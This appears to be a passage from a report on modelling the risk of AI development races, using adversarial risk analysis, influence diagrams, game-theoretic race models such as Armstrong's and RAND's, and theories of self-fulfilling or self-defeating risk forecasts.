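If neither laboratory feels bound by its pledge, both race and the true risk is 20 per cent. If each really does have a 70 per cent chance of keeping its pledge, the risk is

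0.49 × 2% + 0.42 × 10% + 0.09 × 20% = 7%

Gal and Pfeffer distinguish an actor's best strategy, given its beliefs, from what the actor will actually do, and both matter in this example. Racing is the best strategy for each laboratory in either case, but the risk depends on whether the laboratories actually race. The pledges also do some harm, because they make racing look safer to a laboratory that trusts its rival. If each laboratory thought its rival had less than a 45 per cent chance of keeping its pledge, a laboratory that ignored its own pledge would no longer always race.

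The method has had some success at predicting opponents. Gal and Pfeffer used it to build a rock-paper-scissors program that outperformed the top entries from a competition without knowing their strategies in advance. However, researchers can repeat rock-paper-scissors as often as they like, while a laboratory in an AI race has few chances to correct its model of a rival.

Economists usually represent this sort of uncertainty with Bayesian games, in which each player has a "type" that determines its payoffs. Bayesian games and networks of influence diagrams can express the same situations. Converting a Bayesian game into a network of influence diagrams is quick, but the reverse can make the model exponentially larger.

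### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis solves the decision problem for one client rather than for every actor at once. The analyst needs to know only how likely the other actors are to take each action open to them. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) describes the approach as a combination of statistical risk analysis and game theory. The analyst reasons about a rival's decision as a game theorist would, but assigns probabilities to everything the client doesn't know about the rival.

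Suppose the client is laboratory A, which will announce its choice before B decides. A knows what the prize is worth to B but doesn't know L, B's loss in a catastrophe. The analysis has four steps.

1. **State the uncertainty.** A thinks L is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 70.
2. **Solve B's problem for each value of L.** Racing always adds 5 to B's expected prize. If A takes care, it also adds 8 percentage points to the risk, so B races if L is below 62.5. If A races, it adds 10 points, so B races only if L is below 50.
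3. **Collect the results as probabilities.** The table below shows how much of the range leads to each choice.
4. **Solve the client's problem.** A puts the probabilities into its own influence diagram and picks the option with the higher expected payoff.

| B's loss in a catastrophe | Probability | If A takes care, B | If A races, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 50 | 1/3 | races | races |
| 50 to 62.5 | 5/12 | races | takes care |
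| 62.5 to 70 | 1/4 | takes care | takes care |

B therefore races with probability 1/3 + 5/12 = 0.75 if A takes care, and with probability 1/3 if A races. The risk of catastrophe is

A takes care: 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2% = 8%

A races: 1/3 × 20% + 2/3 × 10% = 13.3%

In A's diagram, B's choice is a chance node with two probabilities in its table. The node looks like one that an expert filled in directly, but the analyst derived its probabilities from B's choice and can derive them again if something changes. For example, if a new law adds 15 to B's loss, the range becomes 55 to 85. B then races with probability 0.25 if A takes care and never races if A does, and the risk is 4 or 10 per cent.

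Allowing for the whole range of L shows that restraining A cuts the risk by more than five percentage points. An analyst who used only the midpoint, 55, would conclude that exactly one laboratory races whatever A does, so the risk is 10 per cent either way and restraining A achieves nothing. Banks and colleagues make a similar criticism of standard game theory, which they say relies on point estimates of the opponent's judgements. But a game theorist could avoid this error by giving B several types. Banks and colleagues show that when one side moves first and the other sees the move, adversarial risk analysis and a Bayesian game give the same answer.

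The best choice depends on whom the analysis is for. If A would lose 55 in a catastrophe, its expected payoff is 1 from racing and −3.15 from taking care, so racing is better for A. Taking care would be better for A only if it would lose more than about 133 in a catastrophe. A regulator could use the same table for B's behaviour and conclude that it should stop A from racing.

### Beliefs about beliefs

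The analysis is harder if B can't see A's choice, because B's decision then depends on how likely it thinks A is to race. If B puts this probability at q, it races when

L < 5 / (0.08 + 0.02q)

To predict B, A now needs to know q. But B would estimate q by thinking about A's decision, which depends on what A expects B to do, and so on without end. Banks and colleagues recommend continuing this reasoning until the analyst has no information about the next level, then using a probability distribution that favours no answer.

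Suppose B is as uncertain about A's loss as A is about B's. If the analyst starts with q at 50 per cent, B's probability of racing is 51.9 per cent. Repeatedly using the result as the new q gives 51.1 per cent, then 51.4, and the estimates settle at about 51.3. If the analyst starts by assuming that B expects A to take care, the first estimates are 75, 42, 55 and 50 per cent, so stopping after one or two steps could be misleading.

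The regress does little harm here because uncertainty about L makes the prediction change less with each extra level of reasoning. If everyone knew that L was 55, each extra level would switch the prediction between certain racing and certain care.

Each extra step of thinking ahead also requires more information. Banks and colleagues count four kinds of input for a conventional game: each side's utilities and each side's probabilities for the outcomes. Both sides must know all four. Adversarial risk analysis needs five kinds if the client thinks one step ahead of its rival and seven if it thinks two steps ahead, but nobody besides the client has to agree with them.

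Analysts usually carry out steps 2 and 3 by Monte Carlo simulation. They draw thousands of possible rivals at random and count how often each choice is best for the rival. If they are also unsure how the rival reasons, they can give some probability to a rival that looks for an equilibrium and some to one that doesn't think strategically at all.

### Time slices and simulated actors

In a time-sliced network, arrows run only from earlier periods to later ones. Suppose the loss is 55 for both laboratories, and each chooses the best response to what its rival did last year. If only A raced last year, only A keeps racing and the risk stays at 10 per cent. If both took care last year, both race this year and take care next year, and the risk alternates between 20 and 2 per cent.

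An agent-based model simulates each laboratory separately and can easily make them less synchronised. If each has only a 50 per cent chance of reviewing its policy in any year, there will eventually be a year when just one of them does, after two years on average. From then on, one laboratory races and the other takes care. Which laboratory ends up racing is random, so the analyst needs many runs to see the range of outcomes.

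These models can show how long a reaction takes, which an equilibrium can't. Suppose only A has been racing and a rule now stops it. In the game, B knows about the rule and races at once. In the simulation, B responds to what A did last year, so both take care at first and the risk is 2 per cent. The risk returns to 10 per cent when B next reviews its policy, after about two years on average. If this delay is real, it might be very useful to a regulator that needed two years to draft a rule for B.

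The actors can also learn. Banks and colleagues mention "fictitious play", in which a player predicts its opponent's next move from how often the opponent has made each move. Under suitable conditions, players who all do this converge on a Nash equilibrium. If the two laboratories start with the same expectations, each ends up racing 6/11 of the time, as in the randomised equilibrium. But because they have seen the same history, they always make the same choice, so the average risk is 11.8 per cent rather than the randomised equilibrium's 11.3, even though each laboratory races just as often.

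Both models are open to the Lucas critique, since B might stop relying on last year's conduct as soon as it learned of a new law. Researchers have also put decision nodes into models that run over time. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* lists two such models, interactive dynamic influence diagrams and temporal action graph games, among those designed mostly to make computation easier.

### What each method needs and produces

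| Method | Inputs | Output | Solutions for the race | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent influence diagrams and causal games | Every actor's utilities and information, known to all | Equilibria, and the effects of public and secret interventions | Three if the laboratories choose at once, one if B sees A's choice | Solving linked decisions together and choosing between equilibria |
| Networks of influence diagrams | The same, plus each actor's picture of the others | Each actor's best strategy and its actual behaviour | One in the example with pledges, but there can be several | A separate diagram for each way an actor might decide |
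| Adversarial risk analysis | The client's utilities, and probabilities for the others' aims and beliefs | Probabilities for the others' choices, and advice to the client | One | Judging beliefs about beliefs, and many simulated decisions |
| Time-sliced networks and agent-based models | Rules of behaviour, timing and a starting point | The risk over time | One path, or one spread of paths, for each starting point | Many runs, and finding rules that survive a new policy |

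A method that gives a single solution hasn't necessarily removed the uncertainty about which equilibrium will occur. Adversarial risk analysis moves that uncertainty into the client's probabilities for what its rival believes, and a simulation moves it into the starting point.

### The same cyberattack modelled both ways

In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling*, Vonk, Kononova and colleagues (2026) modelled one problem twice, first with the attacker's choice as a chance node and then with it as a decision node. A state fears a cyberattack on its power grids, ports and other infrastructure. It can share intelligence with allies, strengthen its cyber defences, attack the enemy's networks, ban foreign suppliers from its market, publicly threaten retaliation, or do nothing. The enemy then attacks or doesn't.

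The inputs came from published research and seven junior analysts, who adjusted the ranges once. By drawing values from these ranges, Vonk and colleagues generated 1,000 variants of the problem, which they call semi-synthetic. With the attack as a chance node, market restrictions were most often the best measure. With the attacker as a decision-maker, the defender's choices were very different:

| Measure | Variants in which the defender chose it | Of these, variants with an attack |
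|---|---|---|
| Intelligence sharing | 712 | 15 |
| Market restrictions | 110 | 0 |
| Stronger cyber defences | 99 | 1 |
| Offensive operations | 79 | 3 |
| Public threats, or nothing | 0 | 0 |

The attacker chose not to attack in 981 of the 1,000 variants. Vonk and colleagues explain that a defender who knows what the attacker wants can choose the cheapest measure that will deter it, and intelligence sharing costs much less than market restrictions.

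This looks like a clear demonstration that the type of node matters, but the first result is hard to reconcile with the paper's own inputs. On average, market restrictions cost $400 million and leave a 20 per cent chance of an attack that does about $119 million of damage. Intelligence sharing costs $150 million and leaves a 50 per cent chance of an attack that does about $202 million. The defender's expected total is

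market restrictions: 400 + 0.2 × 119 = $424 million

intelligence sharing: 150 + 0.5 × 202 = $251 million

Intelligence sharing should therefore usually be the best measure in the chance-node version too. The appendix at one point describes the 20 per cent as the chance of deterring an attack, which would make market restrictions look even worse. The paper defines the defender's payoff by subtracting the cost of a measure, but its formula for finding the best measure adds the cost. This may be a misprint. But if the program also added the cost, its results would be biased towards expensive measures, and market restrictions are the most expensive.

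The second result also has a problem. Vonk and colleagues say that the defender doesn't tell the attacker about intelligence sharing, so in the chance-node version it doesn't affect the probability of an attack. In the game, however, the attacker responds as if it had seen every measure. Some of the deterrence in the 697 peaceful variants with intelligence sharing may therefore come from treating a secret measure as a public one. A causal game would let the analyst distinguish secret measures from public ones.

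The examples in these papers are about auctions, baseball, hiring and cyberattacks rather than AI developers, so an analyst studying developers would need new inputs. The analyst could infer a developer's losses from its conduct. In the two-laboratory model, if B once raced while A took care, B's loss must be below 62.5. If B once took care while A raced, its loss must be above 50. Together, these observations would narrow the range from 40–70 to 50–62.5, and the benefit of restraining A would disappear, because B would always do the opposite of A. Real conduct is harder to interpret, because a developer that takes care may fear a catastrophe more than its rivals do, or it may think the prize is smaller or the risk higher.

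## Game-theoretic models of AI races

Since 2013, several groups of researchers have built game-theoretic models of AI races. They work out how much safety each competitor will give up, given what it wants and knows, instead of asking an expert how likely a laboratory is to race. But they have to guess how much winning is worth and how bad a catastrophe would be.

### A race in which safety costs speed

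*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is random and equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

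A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI. The team's "enmity", e, is 0 if it doesn't care who wins and 1 if it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which matters much more if µ is 1 than if µ is 10.

The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about capabilities.

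| Teams know | Safety level in equilibrium (at most 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | µ / (en) |
| Only their own capability | own capability / (en − e + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | for the winner, its lead in capability over the runner-up / e |

To see where the last rule comes from, suppose e is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.2, which it would prefer to losing. The leader therefore cuts its level to 0.3. The runner-up could then tie only by dropping every precaution, which would guarantee a disaster.

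The risk is the average of 1 − s for the winner. With everyone's capability public and µ at least as large as e, it is

risk = 1 − µ / (e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)µⁿ)

For two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, this risk is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 42 per cent. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the risk is 33 per cent. If neither team knows either capability, both choose complete safety and the risk is zero.

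Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know its position in the race gains little by reducing safety. Lowering its safety level from 1 to 0.98 would raise its chance of winning by about one percentage point, but it would lose as much from the added risk of disaster in races it would have won anyway.

When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones gamble, but a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader gambles whenever the runner-up is close behind, even if both teams are strong. The difference in risk between the two cases grows with µ. If µ is 10, the risk is 1.3 per cent when teams know only their own capability and 9.7 per cent when they know everyone's.

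Publicity about teams' capabilities sometimes lowers the risk instead of raising it. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56 per cent if teams know only their own capability and 42 per cent if they know everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this can happen when both µ and enmity are low.

In the game, a law that made laboratories publish their capabilities raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent. A chance node could hold the 33 per cent figure, but an analyst who kept that figure while assessing the law would expect the law to have no effect on the risk.

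### When small leads don't decide the race

In Armstrong's game, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this rule with a probability. If k is a state's score, then

P(state 1 wins) = exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

They call m the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6, and over 99 per cent if m is 50. Armstrong's game is the case in which m is infinite.

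Decisiveness matters most when rivals are closely matched. For two equally capable states that know they are equal and have an enmity of 1, the equilibrium safety level is 2/m. They take full precautions if m is 2, half if m is 4 and a tenth if m is 20.

Publishing capabilities therefore leads states to compete less if they turn out to be far apart and to cut corners if they turn out to be close. As m falls, close rivals become much more careful, because cutting corners then has little effect on who wins. When capabilities are secret, a weak state doesn't know that it is hopelessly behind, so it keeps taking risks. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, publishing capabilities makes the race more dangerous if m is above 6 and safer if m is below 6.

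Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate public figures might have prevented the rush. By contrast, the launch of the Sputnik satellite showed the United States that it was only slightly behind, and the United States sped up. These examples make the mechanism plausible, but the researchers chose them to fit the theory, and nobody has measured m for any of these races. The researchers acknowledge that m is difficult to quantify.

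They also relax the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer of them. With an enmity of 1 and no information about capabilities, each state's safety level can fall by half.

### RAND's game between two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models a simpler choice for countries. Two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each can follow a baseline strategy or accelerate by spending less on reducing risk. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates,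 the other is first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

With invented values of A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.2 and c = 3, the expected payoffs are:

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 6, 6 | 0.6, 5.4 |
| Country 1: accelerates | 5.4, 0.6 | 3, 3 |

Each country does best to copy the other, so there are two equilibria without randomising: both follow the baseline or both accelerate. Game theorists call this a coordination game. If c were 2, a country that accelerated alone would get 6.4, which is better than 6. Both would then accelerate and get 4 each, although they would get 6 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player has a reason to do what leaves both worse off. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

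(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game if the inequality goes the other way. The left-hand side is 2.4 in this example.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that if the United States and China both think being first is worth more than the risk, they will accelerate. If both think the risk is greater, they can cooperate, but they need ways to share information and verify that both are keeping their commitments. They need these because, with the payoffs in the table and c equal to 3, a country should hold back only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that the other will too, so just over 20 per cent doubt is enough to start a race that neither wants.

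This advice doesn't necessarily conflict with Armstrong's result, because verification has to show whether a country is accelerating, while the teams in Armstrong's model learn how capable their rivals are. In practice, an inspector would probably learn both.

In a repeated version of the game, AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries profit from ordinary AI progress until it does. Suppose c is 2, which makes the one-round game a prisoner's dilemma, and each country commits to one strategy until AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI in each round is 10 per cent, both can hold back as long as doing so earns each country at least 0.04 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 80 per cent, holding back must earn at least 1.6 more. Countries are therefore harder to restrain when they think AGI is close.

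### Whether a worse catastrophe deters

In RAND's game, raising c can make cooperation possible, but it can't make a country hold back once its rival has accelerated, because the country then incurs c whether or not it accelerates too.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) centres on a catastrophe that would hurt both players in an AI race. The players are already racing and must decide when to deploy AGI. The loss from a catastrophe appears in the payoffs for both deploying first and coming second, so it cancels out when a player compares the two.

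As a simplified example, suppose that whoever deploys first has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each side loses 100, and otherwise wins a prize worth 10. Deploying first has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, and letting the rival deploy has an expected value of −20. Deploying first is therefore better by 8, and this would be true even if each side lost a million in the catastrophe. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for conditions in which players rationally deploy even though they expect a net loss, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

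He contrasts his theory with RAND's, which he says describes countries before a race begins. The two theories are closer than this suggests, because mutual acceleration is always an equilibrium in RAND's game too. They differ mainly over whether the players can still choose to begin with restraint.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more optimistic. In their game, two states each decide whether to pause the development of superintelligence or race. Racing increases a state's chance of winning but brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. C is the cost of a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely. If the rival pauses, a state does best to pause when

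C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × P(rival wins if both pause) − 1

Here W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and σ is how uncertain the technology is. For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, this comes to about 1.6. By a similar formula, when C is at least 8.9, a state should pause even if its rival races. Both states therefore race when C is below 1.6 and pause when it is above 8.9. Between those values, either outcome is stable.

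If one state is so far ahead that it would win 95 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, it pauses whatever its rival does. The laggard keeps racing unless C is at least 3.9, because racing is its best chance of catching up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, suggests that the laggard's choice depends on how hostile it is, since a moderately adversarial laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

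The models disagree about deterrence because they make different assumptions about what a competitor achieves by holding back when its rival is racing.

| Model | Effect of holding back on the danger, if the rival races | Cost of catastrophe at which holding back is better |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | None | No cost is high enough |
| Tan | None | No cost is high enough |
| Roussel and colleagues, equal states | Risk falls from 15% to 12.3% | 8.9 times the value of winning |
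| The two laboratories | Risk falls from 20% to 10% | 5 times the prize |

Whether two careless developers are much more dangerous than one is partly a technical question. If the danger comes from the first superintelligence, a developer that is sure to lose the race makes little difference by being careful. But if each careless developer adds its own chance of an accident or a theft, being careful reduces the total risk even when the careful developer loses.

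### Penalties and shared prizes

A penalty that falls only on the state that races makes racing less attractive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claims that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

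Suppose that, in RAND's game with c at 2, the threat of sabotage lowers a country's expected payoff from accelerating by 1. Accelerating alone then yields 5.4 instead of 6.4, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, but mutual acceleration is still one too. Only a penalty above 2.4 makes restraint best whatever the other country does. The rival must also notice the acceleration and be willing to carry out its threat, even at the risk of a war. Without that willingness, mutual restraint isn't a subgame perfect equilibrium.

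Tan recommends legal liability, which has the same effect on payoffs. He calculates that liability must reach twice what each player would lose in a catastrophe to close the suicide region. He concedes that a court couldn't collect after human extinction, but argues that a developer can't tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable, so it must take seriously the possibility of paying. That is reasonable for disasters a company could survive, but a developer that expects any failure to be total would have little reason to fear liability.

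Competitors can also agree to share the benefits of winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such an agreement to Armstrong's game, under which the winner gives part of its enormous profits to good causes. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and agree to give away half the profits, and each values a donated sum at 60 per cent of the same sum kept as profit. A successful AI is then worth 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 to the winner and 0.3 to the loser. The loser gets 37.5 per cent as much as the winner instead of nothing, so enmity effectively falls from 1 to 0.625.

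With µ = 2 and capabilities public, the risk of disaster falls from 42 to 28 per cent. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.29 to 0.40, because the lower risk is worth more to it than the profits it gives away. The agreement takes effect only if every competitor joins, so no team can stay out and benefit from the others' caution. But a winner with an extremely powerful AI might be able to ignore its promise, a problem that Bova and colleagues also raise.

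### Unknown payoffs and several equilibria

Nobody has measured the payoffs in any of these games, and modest changes to them can reverse the results. In the RAND example, being first is worth 2.4 to a country that accelerates. The table shows the results if a second accelerating country may add to the danger.

| Cost if one accelerates | Cost if both do | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|
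| 2 | 2 | Both accelerate |
| 3 | 3 | Both hold back, or both accelerate |
| 2 | 5 | Exactly one accelerates |
| 3 | 6 | Both hold back |

Abraham and colleagues describe their model as mathematically neutral, but they assume that two accelerating countries are no more dangerous than one, which leaves only the first two rows. They list this assumption as a limitation and say that changing it would change the game.

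The games also contain guessed probabilities. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster. They cite surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster of this magnitude, but the surveys don't support 15 per cent in particular. If the risk were 5 per cent, C would have to reach 2.9 before two equal states could both pause, compared with 1.6 at 15 per cent. A state that put C at 2 would therefore consider a pause if it assumed a 15 per cent risk, but would race if it assumed 5 per cent.

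The modellers' best reply is that their formulas show what an analyst needs to find out. To use RAND's inequality, an analyst only needs to know whether c is above or below the value of being first. Someone confident that C is above 20 can ignore the difference between 1.6 and 2.9. This reply is less helpful for someone whose estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

A game with several equilibria doesn't produce a forecast, even if the payoffs are right. Roussel and colleagues accept this and say that game theory shows which outcomes are stable, not what a rival will do. In their intermediate case, they expect the outcome to depend on diplomatic trust. To get a probability of catastrophe, an analyst would have to estimate how likely that trust is, which brings back a chance node. But the objection doesn't apply to every model. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that their game has a single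 pure-strategy equilibrium when capabilities are public.

### States as single minds

All these games treat a country or a company as one rational player. Roussel and colleagues admit that "countless nested games" go on inside a country. An American administration that wants to win the next election may reject a pause that would serve the country over 20 years. Roussel and colleagues defend using only two states because few countries have enough computing power and talent to compete, but that doesn't justify treating each state as a single player.

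Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies. But American laboratories announced their own pauses in 2026. Facilitators of the *Intelligence Rising* role-play also noticed that companies told governments safety was important while often neglecting it internally. A treaty between two governments could therefore fail because of a company that neither government fully controls.

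The players must also agree on the payoffs and know that they agree. Suppose one country puts c at 3 and the other puts it at 2. The second accelerates whatever the first does, so the first accelerates too, although it would have preferred mutual restraint. Even if both put c at 3, each may suspect that the other's figure is lower. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that countries may read the same evidence differently. Their case for verification only partly answers this objection, because inspectors can check what a country is doing more easily than how much it fears a catastrophe.

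### Guessing payoffs or guessing probabilities

The games need few numbers. Armstrong's takes three, RAND's one-round game four, and Roussel's five. An analyst can reuse the same numbers for many policies, whereas experts would have to supply 48 probabilities to cover four policies for the two laboratories.

But probabilities are easier to correct. Forecasters can compare their estimates of whether a laboratory will delay a release with what the laboratory does, whereas nobody can look up µ or the enmity between two countries. A wrong guess about payoffs can also distort the results more. In the toy model with one developer, an error of 10 percentage points in the probability of racing changes the estimated risk by only 0.4 points. In RAND's game, lowering c from 2.5 to 2.3 eliminates the cooperative equilibrium.

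An analyst can soften this by treating c as uncertain. If c is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 4, there is a 47 per cent chance that it is below 2.4, in which case both countries are certain to race. An agreement that halved the gap between winning and losing would lower the threshold to 1.2 and the chance to 7 per cent. The analyst can calculate this change from the game, but not from an expert's single probability. Both figures are minimum probabilities of a race, because the countries may also race when c is above the threshold.

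In most of the models, competitors take more precautions when the gap between winning and losing is smaller, whether the modeller calls that gap enmity, winner's advantage or A − B. They also take more precautions when cutting corners does less to help them win. Governments could act on either finding without knowing the exact payoffs, for example by sharing the benefits of AI or by directing research towards methods in which haste brings little advantage.

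The models differ on whether a worse catastrophe deters racing, whether publishing capabilities helps, and how many competitors are best. More teams usually increase the risk in Armstrong's game. But if µ is 10, enmity is 1 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent, because a weak team is less likely to win.

Several of the models build on Armstrong's, so their agreement on the first two points is also weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Nearly all of them assume that taking fewer precautions makes a competitor faster. Abraham and colleagues mention that this could be false if hasty development caused minor accidents and a public backlash then slowed the country responsible. If the backlash delayed that country by more time than it had gained, neither country would accelerate, however much it wanted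 to win. Tan instead expects that such accidents won't slow the race, because the winner will still take everything.

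## Published risk estimates that change behaviour

The laboratories and states in these games react to what they expect one another to do. Real laboratories and states also read forecasts of their own behaviour, which can change their minds. An estimate is reflexive if publishing it changes the probability of the event it describes. A warning of catastrophe is self-defeating if it persuades laboratories to take more care, because the risk ends up lower than the published figure. A forecast of a race is self-fulfilling if it convinces laboratories that they have to race.

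In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Merton gives the example of a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" only for predictions that are false when first made. The bank would have survived for years without the rumour, but whoever started it can later point to the collapse as proof. By contrast, predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit.

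Another of Merton's examples resembles an AI race. Two nations become convinced that war is inevitable, each arms itself against the other's moves, and these preparations help cause the war. Merton mentions self-defeating predictions only in a footnote, where he calls them "suicidal prophecy".

### A figure that is still right after publication

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reflexivity made economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes how three scholars replied in the 1950s that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that comes true even though people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, reached this conclusion for prices, and Herbert Simon reached it for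 election forecasts that draw voters to the leader or the underdog.

Let p be the published risk and R(p) the actual risk once people have read it. When p is 0 per cent, R(p) can't be lower than p, and when p is 100 per cent, R(p) can't be higher. If R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the published figure never makes the actual risk jump, then R(p) must equal p for at least one p from 0 to 100 per cent, and an analyst who publishes that figure will be right.

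In an invented case, the risk is 20 per cent if the analyst publishes zero, and each percentage point in the published figure makes laboratories careful enough to remove 0.9 points of risk, until none is left:

R(p) = 0.20 − 0.9p

Setting R(p) equal to p gives p = 0.20/1.9, or 10.5 per cent. Suppose instead that the laboratories take care only when the published risk is at least 10 per cent. The actual risk is then 2 per cent if they take care and 20 per cent if they don't.

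| Published risk | Actual risk if laboratories respond gradually | Actual risk if they respond only at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 5% | 15.5% | 20% |
| 10.5% | 10.5% | 2% |
| 15% | 6.5% | 2% |
| 20% | 2% | 2% |

With the sudden response, no published figure is correct. The closest is exactly 10 per cent, which is still wrong by eight percentage points.

An analyst who doesn't know the laboratories' threshold has an easier task. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 15 per cent, the chance that the laboratories take care rises smoothly with the published figure. An analyst who publishes 10.4 per cent should expect them to take care with probability 53.6 per cent, which gives a risk of

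0.536 × 2% + 0.464 × 20% = 10.4%

This figure correctly expresses what the analyst knows, although the laboratories will make the risk either 2 or 20 per cent.

The theorem shows that a correct figure exists, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that forecasters would have to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe them. Suppose scepticism halves the gradual response, so that each percentage point in the published estimate lowers the risk by only 0.45 points. If an analyst expects full belief and publishes 10.5 per cent, the actual risk will be 15.3 per cent. The correct figure would have been 13.8 per cent.

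Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases where a public prediction would otherwise defeat itself.

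### The same forecast in two games

Whether a forecast of racing defeats or fulfils itself depends on the game. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. The two laboratories are hermits when each loses 55 in a catastrophe, because each wants to race only if its rival probably won't. The countries in RAND's game are trackers when each loses 3 from acceleration, because each wants to hold back only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that the other will too.

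Suppose that an analyst publishes one probability of racing for both competitors, and that both believe it.

| Published chance that each one races | Two laboratories | RAND's two countries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Both race | Both hold back |
| 50% | Both race | Both accelerate |
| 90% | Both take care | Both accelerate |

A reassuring forecast is dangerous for the laboratories but helpful for the countries. If a forecast gives both laboratories the same probability, it can come true only at 6/11, where each is indifferent between racing and taking care. Forecasts that only A will race, or that only B will, also come true.

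These three forecasts are the game's three Nash equilibria. A published forecast that both laboratories believe can therefore determine which equilibrium occurs, although the payoffs alone can't.

Palacio-Vera concludes that the main difficulty is making a good forecast when there are enough hermits, and being believed when nearly everyone is a tracker. A forecaster whom all the trackers believe can make a correct public prediction even when a correct private one is impossible.

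### Revising the estimate after each reaction

An analyst who can't work out R in advance could publish an estimate, see what happens and revise it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this process for machine-learning models, and shares its main title with Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's later paper. In one example, a bank charges a borrower more interest because its model predicts a high risk of default. The extra interest makes default more likely, so the model no longer fits the data and the bank retrains it.

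Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data that its own use produces gives the same model back. In the invented case with a gradual response, 10.5 per cent is stable. An analyst who starts by publishing 20 per cent and then always publishes the latest actual risk would go through

20%, 2%, 18.2%, 3.6%, 16.7%, …

Each revision reduces the estimate's distance from 10.5 per cent by a tenth, so it takes 22 revisions to get within one percentage point. If each percentage point in the published estimate lowered the risk by 1.1 points instead of 0.9, the revisions would move away from the stable figure and eventually alternate between 0 and 20 per cent.

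The general condition for retraining to converge is

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the model's error grows as the model moves away from the best fit, and β measures how sensitive the fitting process is to a change in the data. Each round multiplies the error by at most εβ/γ, which is 0.9 in the example if the analyst measures squared error.

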